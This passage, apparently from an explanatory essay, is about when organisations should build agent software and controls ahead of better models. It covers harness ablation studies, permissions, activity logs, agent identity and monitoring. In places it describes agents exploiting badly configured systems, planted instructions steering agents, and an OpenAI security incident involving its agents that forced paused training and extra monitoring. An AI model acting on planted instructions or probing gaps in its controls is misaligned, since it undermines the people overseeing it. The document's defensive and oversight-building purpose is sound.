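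### Claude Code as an early bet

Anthropic's Claude Code is the best-known product built ahead of its model. Its creator, Boris Cherny, said on the podcast The Light Cone, "We build for the model six months from now" (transcribed by Versolexis). Cherny wrote the first version in September 2024, when the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was poor at programming. At the public launch in February 2025, Claude Code wrote perhaps 10% of his code. In June 2026, *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Cherny had written no code by hand for about eight months.

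By that measure, agents became good enough around October 2025, eight months after the launch and 13 after the first prototype. A six-month forecast would have been too short. The error did little harm, because the early version was quick to build and already useful. According to Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer* (2026), Cherny built it in a couple of days, and a fifth of Anthropic's engineers used the first internal release on its first day. They used it to run routine commands and write unit tests, which are small checks on individual pieces of a program. When a product is useful enough to justify its upkeep while the organisation waits for better agents, *h* is close to zero or even negative, and under the rule the organisation should build it immediately, whatever the forecast.

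Claude Code was also only partly a bet on future models. Cherny describes a "product overhang", meaning that the model of the time could already do things that no existing product let it do. To that extent, the team was drawing out abilities the model already had, which didn't require predicting future ones.

Few organisations are in Anthropic's position. It trains the models, so it could make them better at the work its product needed, whereas a customer can only wait for the next release. It also wanted a coding product partly to help it build better coding models. The forecast also proved right for a particular kind of program. Cherny told Platformer that coding is solved for the fairly simple codebases his team works on, but not for the large, complicated ones at places such as NASA.

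Anthropic stands to gain from this advice, since a customer who builds for the next Claude model will probably buy it. Rahul Sengottuvelu, chief technology officer of the finance software company Ramp, says in *Office Hours*, Anthropic's published series of conversations with customers, that Ramp builds for what will be available in three to six months, because a product designed for today's models may be out of date when it ships. But he adds that the product also has to work today, or Ramp would have no business. Ramp therefore keeps paying for some parts that it expects to throw away.

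Such accounts leave out the failures, because a vendor is unlikely to interview a team that built for a capability that didn't arrive. Cherny admits to being wrong about half the time. A team can tolerate that when a prototype takes two days, but it is ruinous when each attempt takes nine months. The advice to build six months ahead is therefore best supported for small, quick projects that are somewhat useful from the start.

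### When being early is the costlier mistake

Anthropic is much more cautious about data centres. These take one to two years to build or reserve, so its chief executive, Dario Amodei, must decide how much computing power to buy before he knows what customers will pay for. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic would go bankrupt if it bought enough for tenfold annual growth and was "just off by a year". The Decoder reports that he wants to buy only as much as Anthropic could pay for even in a 10th-percentile scenario.

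Buying for the 10th percentile of demand means adding capacity only when there is a 90% chance that customers will need it. Under the timing rule, this makes sense if a month of excess capacity costs nine times as much as a month of shortage. The same company can therefore reasonably build a harness before the model is ready but wait to build a data centre until it is almost sure of the demand. The comparison is loose because the rule assumes that costs rise steadily with each month of error, while bankruptcy happens all at once. A company that could not survive building too early should set a limit on what it commits before it calculates the best date.

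Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion, much of it arranged in early 2026, before the company's revenue rose sharply. Google and the chip company Broadcom had agreed to support much of the financing if certain payments stopped, so they and the lenders took on part of the financial risk of expanding early. A smaller organisation can similarly leave some of the risk with a supplier by renting software month by month, even at a higher price, until it knows that agents can do the job.

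Long lead times make such decisions harder because the organisation must commit using older evidence. Epoch AI argues that uncertainty about returns keeps investors from spending vastly more on computing power, even though one economic model puts the ideal investment in AI today at $25 trillion. Shortening the lead time may be worth paying for. In the worked example, a company that could build in five months instead of nine could wait six months before starting. It would still finish on the same date and would have two or three more model releases to learn from.

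### Organisations that switched too soon

The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, the work of 700 full-time human agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company's focus on cost had lowered quality. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting people for customer service again.

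Commonwealth Bank of Australia changed course faster. In July 2025 it said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The staff's union replied that calls were increasing and the bank was offering overtime to handle them. In August the bank apologised, admitted the jobs had not been redundant and let the employees stay.

Both companies' main mistake was to act as though they could already do without people, rather than to build the system early. When to reduce staff is a separate decision from when to build, with a different balance of costs. If staff leave too soon, customers suffer and the company may have to recruit and train replacements. If they leave too late, the company pays some unnecessary wages. Suppose a month with too few people costs four times as much as a month with too many. Under the same rule, the company should then wait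 until there is an 80% chance that agents are good enough. In the worked example, that is 21 months away, although the system itself should be ready in 11.

The company can use the ten months in between to find out. Ramp ran one large piece of agent-written code alongside its existing testing system for several weeks and compared the two before relying on the new one. Once a system exists, the company can run a trial like this to see whether agents do the job, instead of forecasting it. It needs a forecast only for steps it must begin long before they take effect, such as freezing recruitment.

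Surveys suggest that many companies have got the timing wrong, but they are a poor measure of it. Orgvue, which sells workforce planning software, reported in 2025 that 39% of the business leaders it surveyed had made employees redundant because of AI, and that 55% of those leaders admitted to making wrong decisions about the redundancies. Some may have meant that they dismissed the wrong people, rather than that the technology failed.

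In a 2025 survey by S&P Global Market Intelligence, 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives, up from 17% a year earlier. The survey covered AI projects of every kind, and a high rate of abandonment isn't always a bad sign. A company that keeps two of ten cheap prototypes has abandoned most of its initiatives but may have spent its money well. The often-quoted figure that companies will cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 is a prediction Gartner made in June 2025, not a count of actual cancellations.

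These cases and surveys date from 2024 and 2025, when agents were much weaker, so they are poor evidence that a company replacing staff today would have to reverse the decision. They do show that managers can badly overestimate a system, and newer models don't remove that risk. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives an example from medicine. The software company Epic sold hospitals a sepsis-prediction tool that had looked accurate in the company's own tests. In use, it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The tool was a predictive model, not an agent, but the hospitals needed to test it on their own patients first, just as companies need to test agents on their own work.

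### Do organisations set the pace?

So far the date of readiness has depended on how long a system takes to build. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that human and organisational change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than progress in capabilities will, though they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They treat this bottleneck as the starting point for analysis and ask how drug testing could become faster.

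Slow change makes preparing for better agents less urgent only if an organisation's rivals and customers are slow too, because being late then costs it less. When the organisation itself is slow to change, preparing becomes more urgent because the lead time is longer. Suppose the software takes nine months to build, but retraining staff and rewriting procedures takes 15. To be ready in 11 months, the company should have started four months ago. If slow competitors also make being late no more costly than being ready, the target date moves to 15 months from now and the company should start now. In both cases, it has less time to spare than a plan based on the software alone would suggest.

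Cherny made a related argument to Platformer using the history of the tractor, which took more than half a century to outnumber horses on American farms. Farmers had to learn to use tractors, horses were often cheaper, and the early machines worked for some crops but not others. The last reason weakens the comparison as evidence about organisations, because farmers were partly waiting for better tractors. Cherny's other example fits better. Companies became more productive when they reorganised their work around personal computers, but not when they only added a computer to a paper-based office.

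Anthropic's experience shows why the reorganisation takes time even when the model is ready. According to Lichtenberg, Cherny told a Fortune conference that once Claude Code took over writing code, reviewing it became the bottleneck. After Anthropic automated much of the review, the main constraints were security and keeping the code maintainable. A company that prepares only to hand work to agents will have them producing it faster than anyone can check it. The nine months in its plan should therefore include time to expand capacity for review and the steps that follow.

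Small companies have less to reorganise. When Cherny asked an audience of founders from the start-up programme Y Combinator whether Claude Code wrote all their code, about half raised their hands. This was an informal count of unusually keen users, but it is consistent with organisational change causing much of the delay. Some of an established company's competitors may therefore move faster than it does.

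Kapoor and colleagues present their view as the premise of a new research organisation that will study these bottlenecks, and they don't estimate how long organisational change takes. Their claim is most convincing for work that depends on regulators, large staffs or the cooperation of other firms. A planner can check whether it applies by looking up how long the organisation's last major software change took, from approval to everyday use, and can then use that as the lead time instead of the supplier's estimate.

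## Which agent software loses its value when models improve?

An organisation that has a system ready early will have to replace the parts that new models make obsolete. It can reduce that work if it can tell in advance which parts those will be.

At its simplest, a harness runs a loop. It sends the model the task and the history so far, carries out the action in the model's reply, adds the result to the history, and repeats. Most harnesses do much more. They make the model write a plan before it acts, lead it through a fixed sequence of steps, or clear its history when the text gets too long. They may also give it narrow tools instead of a general command line, retry failed steps according to a rule, or have a second agent check the work.

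The software that loses its value is mostly compensating components, which developers build to make up for particular weaknesses of current models. A developer adds a forced planning step because they believe the model would otherwise start work without thinking, and a checking agent because they believe it can't judge its own work. If a newer model no longer has the weakness, the component still takes time and money to run, and it may keep the model from using a better method of its own. Some parts don't make up for a weakness and are still needed however capable the model becomes, such as the connection that lets it read the company's sales records.

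### Parts that companies have thrown away

The best-documented case is a harness for building complete web applications, which Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic described in March 2026. An earlier version ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work too soon as it neared the limit of the text it could process. Summarising the history did not fix this, so the harness periodically cleared the history and started a fresh agent with handover notes. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly did not stop early, so Rajasekaran dropped the resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls them "dead weight" on the newer model.

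Rajasekaran used three agents with Opus 4.5. A planner expanded a short request into a specification, a builder worked through it one feature at a time, and an evaluator clicked through the result and rejected faulty work. When Rajasekaran requested a program for making video games, the three agents cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent, but their games worked, while the single agent's game didn't respond to the controls.

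After Opus 4.6 came out, Rajasekaran stopped dividing the work into single features, and the builder still worked coherently for over two hours on a music program. Rajasekaran kept the planner, because the builder attempted less without it, and kept the evaluator, but had it check the whole build instead of each feature. The evaluator was unnecessary on tasks the new model already did well, but still useful on harder ones. In the music program, it found that the record button did not record anything.

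The software company Vercel simplified an agent that answers employees' questions by querying company data. Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent's tools* reports that replacing the agent's specialised tools with a single tool for running commands raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. ZenML's *Simplifying Text-to-SQL Agents by Removing 80% of Tools* (2025) adds that the old version had 18 tools and that the new one, running on Opus 4.5, was 3.5 times as fast. On a small test, the gain in success could reflect only one or two questions. The comparison also doesn't show that the specialised tools ever helped, so they may have been a mistake from the start rather than a remedy that newer models made unnecessary.

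Cherny, who built Claude Code, says in the interview transcribed by Versolexis that work on a harness might improve performance by 10% to 20% before the next model wipes out the gain. He says no part of Claude Code was around six months earlier. Claude Code used to list every file the model read, so that users could step in when it read the wrong one. Once the model rarely made that mistake, the team hid the details, but some users had come to like seeing them and objected, so the team added a setting to bring them back.

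Developers also discard parts of their agent software for reasons unrelated to new models. The agent company Manus had rebuilt its framework four times by July 2025, and Ji (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, attributes the rebuilds to better ways of choosing what the model sees. A follow-up on another blog, also called *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (2025), reports that Manus had changed its harness again by December, partly to handle long histories and coordination between agents.

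These are companies' accounts of their own products, and apart from Vercel's, they give no success rates from before and after the change.

### Does the gain from a harness shrink?

A better test runs weaker and stronger models on the same tasks, giving each model both a simple and an elaborate set-up. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected such results from the leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on fixing real bugs. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared teams of agents with single agents on short programming and mathematics problems. A gain in percentage points has to shrink as scores approach 100%, so the table also shows the share of the simple set-up's failures that the elaborate one removed.

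| Elaborate set-up and test | Gain with the weaker model | Gain with the stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, SWE-bench Verified | 13.6 points, 29% of failures (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 5.5 points, 16% of failures (Claude 4 Sonnet) |
| SWE-agent, SWE-bench Verified | 9.6 points, 20% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 4.1 points, 12% (Claude 4 Sonnet) |
| Team of agents, MBPP programming problems | 16.0 points, 33% (ChatGPT) | 1.2 points, 6% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
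| Team of agents, HumanEval programming problems | 20.7 points, 63% (ChatGPT) | 3.0 points, 31% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
| Debating agents, GSM8K mathematics problems | 8.0 points, 35% (ChatGPT) | 0.8 points, 13% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |

The gain shrank in every row by either measure. But Gao and colleagues took the ChatGPT scores from the papers that introduced each team of agents, and the researchers who wrote those papers had an incentive to present the agents well. On AIME, the hardest mathematics test in the study, the team still consistently beat the single agent, though it processed 220 times as much input text.

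Fixed workflows have a similar history. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists published GPT-4o scores on SWE-bench Verified of 23.2% with SWE-agent, which lets the model choose its own steps, and 38.8% with Agentless, which confines it to a narrow procedure. With Opus 4.5, a minimal harness that also let the model choose its steps scored 76.8%. The scores come from different teams, so the comparison is rough.

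Hu and colleagues also ran their own experiment with ten Qwen and DeepSeek models, comparing mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness, with OpenCode, a full product. On 300 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead fell from about 6 points (18 tasks) with the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 points (eight tasks) with the strongest. Chance could explain much of that change. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode hardly helped the weakest, helped the middle ones most, and led by only two tasks with the strongest.

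The pattern reversed on ProgramBench, a harder benchmark that requires an agent to write a whole program from scratch that behaves like an existing one. Only the newest models consistently gained from OpenCode, by 8.8 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 7.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) suggests that weak models gain so little because they often fail to load the guidance a harness offers, or load it and then don't follow it.

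The value of an elaborate harness therefore seems to rise and then fall as models improve. A weak model can't use the harness, a better one needs it to do the task, and a strong one can do the task without it. The harness's value peaks later for harder tasks, so the same new model can make it redundant for fixing bugs but useful for the first time for writing whole programs. This is also consistent with Rajasekaran's evaluator, which became useless on some tasks but stayed useful on others.

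In machine-learning competitions, the best models seem to be past the point where elaborate harnesses help most. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested agents on 30 past competitions, with 24 hours for each. With the model GLM 5.2, a single agent session with a few simple tools earned a medal in 62.5% of them, compared with 47.1% for the best of four elaborate harnesses. An elaborate harness did better only with the smaller Gemma 4 31B, and the difference was within the margin of error. On a subset of 14 tasks, running three agents in parallel and letting them message one another cut the medal rate from 55.7% to 33.3%.

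The single session was less plain than it sounds, because it ran inside OpenCode, which the other study used as its elaborate harness. By far the largest gain that Brilliantov and colleagues measured came from letting the model read files, run code and see the errors instead of only writing text. The strong models no longer needed the machinery on top of that, such as search procedures and teams of agents, but this machinery can still save money. Model usage cost $1.95 a run with one of the elaborate harnesses and $12.12 with the single session, which sent its whole history again at every step.

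In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) predicted before collecting any data that stronger models would depend less on their harness, but the results contradicted this. Starace tested five models, each with three harnesses, on questions that required searching the web and reading files. On the harder questions, the choice of harness changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 points, more than it changed the scores of the two smaller Claude models, but it changed GPT-5.5's score by only 6 points.

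The figure of 28 leaves out runs that a software defect spoiled, and it falls to 14 if those runs count as failures. The simplest harness also had different web tools from the other two, so planning and checking may not account for the whole difference. Starace, like Hu and colleagues, ran every model with its reasoning mode off, which probably made a separate planning step more useful than usual. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that the strongest model needs the least help.

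*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that, across 260 configurations, adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. The effect also depended on the kind of task. Teams did up to 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis that divides into separate parts, and up to 70% worse on planning where each step depends on the last.

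*PACE* (2026) gives reasons to doubt the 45% threshold. Low and high scores came from different benchmarks, so the threshold may only separate tasks that suit teams from tasks that don't. In customer service tests, *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) found that a single agent was the better choice at every level of ability, though few cases were clearly below 45%. Customers reveal what they need gradually, so nobody can divide the work in advance. Whether a job divides into independent parts is probably a better guide than the current success rate.

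### How far "The Bitter Lesson" reaches

"The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton, gives the general argument for expecting compensating components to lose their value. Sutton argues that, over 70 years of AI research, methods that exploit growing computing power have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers wrote their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped for a while, but progress levelled off, and large-scale search and learning overtook these programs. Brilliantov and colleagues see a similar pattern in their own results.

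A harness that makes a model plan, write and test in a fixed order contains human knowledge about how to work, so Sutton's bitter lesson seems to apply. But Sutton accepts that built-in knowledge helps in the short term, which matters to a company with customers to serve this year. Search is also one of the two methods he recommends, so his essay gives no reason to discard a harness that uses more computing power to run ten attempts and keep the best one.

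General tools can even gain value as models improve. According to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 49% on SWE-bench Verified in late 2024 with only a command line and a text editor, and Claude Code still relies on the same two tools. Their design depends very little on assumptions about what the model can't do, so a newer model makes little of it obsolete.

Harness design still matters. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a comparison of six harnesses on 100 programming tasks in which one model's success rate varied by up to 44 points. But a bigger harness isn't necessarily better. Moving Opus 4.5 to Claude Code added 36 points on CORE-Bench, but in *SWE-Serve* (2026), Claude Opus 5 scored 69.8% in Claude Code and 75.5% in a minimal harness. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases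 of the harness Qwen Code with the same model. Later releases used nearly twice as much text and did not fix significantly more bugs, although the test had only 50 tasks, too few to detect a gain of a few points.

A component that compensates for a model's weakness is worth building only if it will stay useful long enough to recover its cost. Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 tasks a month, and adding a checking agent would raise the success rate from 50% to 60%. If each extra success is worth $40 and the checker costs $1,000 a month to run, the company gains $3,000 a month. A checker that costs $9,000 to build would then take three months to pay for itself, so it is worth building only if a model that makes it redundant is more than three months away.

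Cherny's alternative is to wait for the next model and get the improvement without extra work. For the company in the example, waiting five months would mean 500 more failed tasks, which its customers might not forgive. The calculation also assumes that the checker works, but a checking agent helps only if the working agent can act on its criticism. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats.

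### The removal test

Nobody can predict which model will make a part redundant, so an organisation has to test. When developers add a part, they should record the weakness it makes up for, which model had it, and how often it appeared. For example, they might record that the harness restarts the agent after a long history because the model stopped early in nine of 40 long tasks in March. If nobody can write such an entry for an existing part, that part is an obvious candidate for removal. Each part also needs a switch so that developers can turn it off without rewriting the rest.

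When a new model arrives, the developers run the same tasks with the full harness and then with one part turned off at a time. Rajasekaran first cut the harness back drastically, could not match the original results, and could not tell which of the missing parts mattered. Removing one part at a time solved that problem, but it can hide the value of parts that overlap. If a retry rule and a checking agent catch the same mistakes, the results get worse only when both are off. The developers should therefore also compare the full harness with one that has all the seemingly unnecessary parts removed.

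Adding a part to a bare harness may not show how it affects a full one. When Hu and colleagues added parts one at a time to mini-SWE-agent on ProgramBench, file-editing tools and helper agents designed for that kind of task raised scores by 3.5 to 5.9 points. Compressing the history cut the text sent to the model by more than half but lowered scores by 4 to 5 points. Yet the version with every part, including compression, scored highest. Researchers would have to run that version without compression to learn whether compression still lowered its score.

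Small tests are easy to misread. If turning off the checking agent loses seven successes and gains three over 100 tasks, the checker may still make no difference, because chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. It also helps to decide before the test how much a success is worth. If the checker costs $2 a task and its true effect is to save four tasks in 100, each saved task costs $50, which is too much if a success is worth $40.

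A higher average can also hide worse results on hard tasks. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) describes an optimised harness that raised an agent's average success rate but left it less able to solve harder problems than the original harness did. Developers should measure performance on hard tasks separately, and may decide to keep a checker for those tasks alone. They should also retest parts that failed with earlier models, since a stronger model may be able to use them.

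For written instructions, Cherny recommends the quicker method of deleting the whole instruction file and putting lines back one at a time, only when the model goes wrong without them. He expects to put back fewer lines with each new model. This works where mistakes do little harm and someone notices them.

The removal test is unsuitable for parts that limit damage, such as restrictions on what an agent may delete or spend. A hundred runs without an accident are consistent with an accident rate of up to 3%, and a test on ordinary tasks includes no attackers. Some protections also weaken as models improve. Anthropic points out that giving an agent credentials with narrow permissions relies on an assumption about what Claude can't do with them, so its engineers moved the credentials out of reach of the code Claude writes.

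## Which infrastructure should be ready before agents become more capable?

An organisation should build a control early if the need for it grows with agents' capability and building it takes longer than the warning the organisation is likely to get. Spending limits, for example, become more useful as agents improve, because more capable agents get more work and more access, whereas a forced planning step stops being useful once models plan well without it.

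Infrastructure should be ready early if it will matter more as agents improve and will take a long time to build. Access rules for all of a company's systems meet both conditions, since they matter more with every new model and take months to work out. A monthly cap on model usage also matters more as agents do more, but someone can set it in an afternoon, so it can wait until the bills rise. A custom planning system might take nine months to build, but better models will probably make it unnecessary.

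An organisation may get no more warning than the gap between two model releases, which was less than three months for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. If a control takes nine months to build and the length of task agents can handle doubles every 3.6 months, that length will have grown nearly sixfold by the time the control is finished. The organisation could hold its agents back until then, but it would lose the benefit of using them. Most such controls take few resources to keep ready, and not having them leads to large losses, so the timing rule implies finishing them early.

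Permissions, records and backups are also a fairly safe investment if progress slows. They protect a company against its own employees' mistakes and against outside attackers, so they would be of some use even if agents never improved again.

### What late safeguards cost OpenAI

OpenAI had to build such controls in a hurry in summer 2026. On 20 July, after a security incident that involved its agents and affected the AI company Hugging Face, it temporarily shut down a service its training runs relied on. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment while engineers hardened research environments and extended monitoring.

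On 7 August, early evidence suggested that a new model, Astra, might have hacking abilities that OpenAI's risk framework classes as critical. The company restricted Astra to more secure environments, and in the following week the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59%. According to OpenAI, the allocation to other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that Astra-class models' share of the computing in the runs OpenAI analysed fell from about a quarter to about a tenth, while the total fell by only about 2%. The restrictions therefore mostly shifted research to other models. But researchers had presumably been using Astra because they expected more from it, so the same amount of computing may have produced less on other models.

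OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had focused its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. After the incident, staff reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. They strengthened isolation, cut standing privileges (permissions that remain in force when nobody needs them) and began improving the security logs. The company reported "great cost and delays". In mid-August, many workloads had still not resumed, and OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

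OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the model use being monitored. Over a year, that adds up to more than ten weeks' worth of the monitored computing, far more than a two-week pause, so the amount of computing alone is not enough reason to conclude that OpenAI should have acted sooner. The better arguments for acting sooner are the harm to another company and the bad timing, since OpenAI had to rebuild its environments just as its most capable model needed them. OpenAI could have connected every workload to the monitoring system in advance, then switched the monitoring on as the risk rose.

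The product was also delayed only briefly. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra about a month after the August restrictions. A company with fewer engineers would probably need longer. Kahn also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who expects AI progress "to increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring".

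### Permissions, records and identity

Permissions determine which files, systems and money an agent can use. Isolation confines the agent to an environment with few connections to anything else. Better models don't remove the need for either, because organisations give them more to do. If a new model is a tenth as likely to cause damage on a task, but an organisation gives it 30 times as many tasks, the number of damaging mistakes triples.

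More capable agents are also better at finding gaps in the controls. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, advises organisations to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit badly configured systems. Withholding a permission from an agent also limits the damage from planted instructions, whether or not the model recognises them.

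In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how an organisation can grant an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. One answer is to run the agent for a few weeks on copies of the data, then grant only the access it used. This will sometimes block a rare but legitimate action, which a person will then have to approve.

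An activity record lists what each agent read and did, for whom, and who approved it. These records become more important as agents work longer without supervision and as models' written reasoning becomes a less reliable guide to their behaviour. Logging is easy to start because the harness already carries out every action and can record it. A company that postpones logging can't recreate the missing records later. Checking the records costs more than keeping them. At OpenAI's estimated ratio of 20%, a company that spends $50,000 a month running agents would spend another $10,000 monitoring them. That estimate is for training and evaluating OpenAI's own advanced models, so an ordinary company might spend less, for example by checking only the actions that change something.

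Records are of little use if they name the wrong person. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article, warns that people commonly share their own passwords with agents, so that nobody can tell the employee's actions from the agent's. OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. If agents at an organisation with the same ratio used employees' accounts, about three-quarters of the working time recorded under employees' names would belong to agents. Better models make agents' actions even harder to identify, because their work looks more like a person's.

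The remedy is to give each agent its own account, link it to the person it acts for, and issue credentials that expire soon after the task. NIST considers existing standards good enough to start with inside a company. The main ones are OAuth 2.0, which lets a user grant a program limited access without sharing a password, and SPIFFE, which gives running programs identities that other software can verify. But a reader who commented on the article rightly pointed out that an agent can switch tools or hand work to another agent halfway through a task, so each step may be properly authorised even though the task as a whole no longer matches what the user approved.

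### Undoing mistakes

In OpenAI's new procedure, the monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the alert is among the most serious, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm before they are expected to pause the work. Many companies would take much longer to notice a problem. If an agent changes 200 customer records an hour and someone spots an error after three days, there are 14,400 changes to check. A faster agent would leave more changes to check, even if it made fewer mistakes per change.

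Organisations therefore need ways to reverse agents' actions, such as saved earlier versions of files, deletions that staff can undo, and a delay before payments leave the account. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out that these are useful immediately, even if no other organisation has them, but that people may supervise agents less carefully if mistakes are easy to undo. Some harms can't be reversed, such as a stranger reading a confidential document or a robot injuring someone. Actions that could cause such harm need a control beforehand, usually a person's approval.

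### Usable data and people to review the work

Company data only partly meets the two conditions. Better models can read untidy spreadsheets, match names spelled differently and write missing documentation, so a company that spends a year tidying formats may be doing work the next model would do in a day. But a model can't work out a discount that a sales manager agreed by telephone and never wrote down. If two price lists differ, someone with authority has to decide which one applies.

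Someone also has to decide who may see which information. Booth and colleagues ask how to judge the sensitivity of information that an agent has combined from several sources. For example, a travel calendar, a list of meeting rooms and a lawyer's invoice might each be harmless alone but could together reveal a planned merger. A more capable agent is more likely to make the connection. Recording decisions, naming an owner for each important source and setting access rules should therefore come early, while most of the data tidying can wait.

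Reviewers are the hardest part to add quickly. Suppose agents produce 500 drafts a week and an employee needs 15 minutes to check each one, for a total of 125 hours. If output grows tenfold and the agents improve enough that employees need to check only one draft in five, review time still doubles to 250 hours a week. The remaining mistakes may also be harder to spot, as the graders of freelance projects found when the agents' work began to look finished.

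Asking people to approve every request works poorly because employees who see a hundred harmless ones a day will learn to click "allow". NIST compares this to an attack that sends a user repeated login requests until the user approves one to make them stop. Chan and colleagues describe an alternative called an oversight layer, in which a monitoring system picks out the cases that need attention and a person can step in. A company can check whether its reviewers are paying attention by adding known errors to their queue and counting how many they catch.

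AI systems may take over much of this reviewing. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, and Chan and colleagues think AI could eventually catch problems better than people do. If so, the need for human reviewers might peak and then fall. A company would still need some people who know the work well enough to judge whether the AI reviewers are right. Such people often learn by doing the routine tasks that agents now take over, and it would be risky to stop training them because of a forecast.

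The table gives a suggested first version of each control for a single process, such as handling refunds. The amounts of effort are rough guesses for a medium-sized company.

| Control | First version | Rough effort | What takes longest to extend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions and isolation | Read-only access, a short list of allowed network addresses | One to two weeks | Finding old accounts and passwords across the company |
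| Activity records | A log of every action, stored where the agent can't alter it | A few days, plus storage | Agreeing how long to keep personal data |
| Identity | A separate account for each agent, linked to a person | About a week | Replacing older systems that accept only shared passwords |
| Reversal | Daily copies, recoverable deletions, delayed payments | One to three weeks | Rehearsing recovery across connected systems |
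| Usable data | One agreed source for prices and orders, with a named owner | Two to six weeks | Settling which records are right |
| Review | Two trained reviewers and a queue sorted by risk | Several hours a week each | Training people to judge difficult cases |

One person doing the technical and data tasks one after another would need six weeks to three months. Getting the whole company ready could easily take a year, much longer than the notice it would get of a new model.

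### What no organisation can build alone

Suppose an agent orders $20,000 of parts from a supplier on a customer's behalf. The customer's internal records may show who authorised the order, but the supplier can't see them, so it needs another way to find out who is responsible for the agent.

Chan and colleagues use the term *agent infrastructure* for technical systems and shared rules outside the agents that shape how they interact with the world. Its functions are to attribute actions to particular agents and people, shape agents' interactions, and detect and remedy harm. Attribution starts with identity binding, which links an agent or its actions to a person or company that can answer for them, somewhat like a car's number plate. The identity doesn't have to be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only for good reason. An agent ID would identify one running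 copy of an agent, along with any certificates that belong to it.

When an agent signs in to a shop with a customer's account, the shop can trace the agent's actions to that account. But the login does not connect the agent's activity at one shop with its activity at another, or connect a helper agent to the agent that created it. A shared ID could do both, but only if other organisations recognise it. It could also deter whistleblowers by reducing anonymity, and help attackers single out valuable agents.

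Certificates can also mislead. Chan and colleagues cite the company TRUSTe, now TrustArc, which certified websites' privacy practices, often without checking them. One study found that the sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified sites, presumably because dubious sites had the most to gain from certification.

It may be possible to trace some agents to the accounts behind them without registering every agent. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes that an authority place distinctive text, called a canary, where an agent will read it. The company that supplies the model then searches its records for the text to find the agent's account. In tests on real agents, simple canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to evade them, and canaries based on meaning survived paraphrasing. The method needs cooperation from a few large suppliers rather than the whole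 internet. But it can't trace an agent running a model on someone's own computers, because no supplier has records to search.

Incident reporting also has to involve more than one organisation. The developer of an agent may never see the harm it does to somebody else, so Chan and colleagues want affected people, and even other agents, to be able to report it. Companies may hesitate to report their own failures for fear of bad publicity. Aviation reduces this problem by keeping reports confidential, so the whole industry can learn from one company's mistake.

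The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA contains ten voluntary practices, the last three of which cover coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and publishing information. It also defines near-misses, so that organisations can learn from cases that ended without harm. Its definition of a control incident excludes actions that an attacker caused by planting instructions, because it classes those actions as instructed. A company that recorded only control incidents would therefore miss one of the most persistent problems with agents, so it should record these attacks too.

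In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that NIST's guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance recommends a channel for outsiders to report incidents and contact with the affected parties, but these practices are voluntary, so victims can't insist on either.

### The state of standards at the end of 2026

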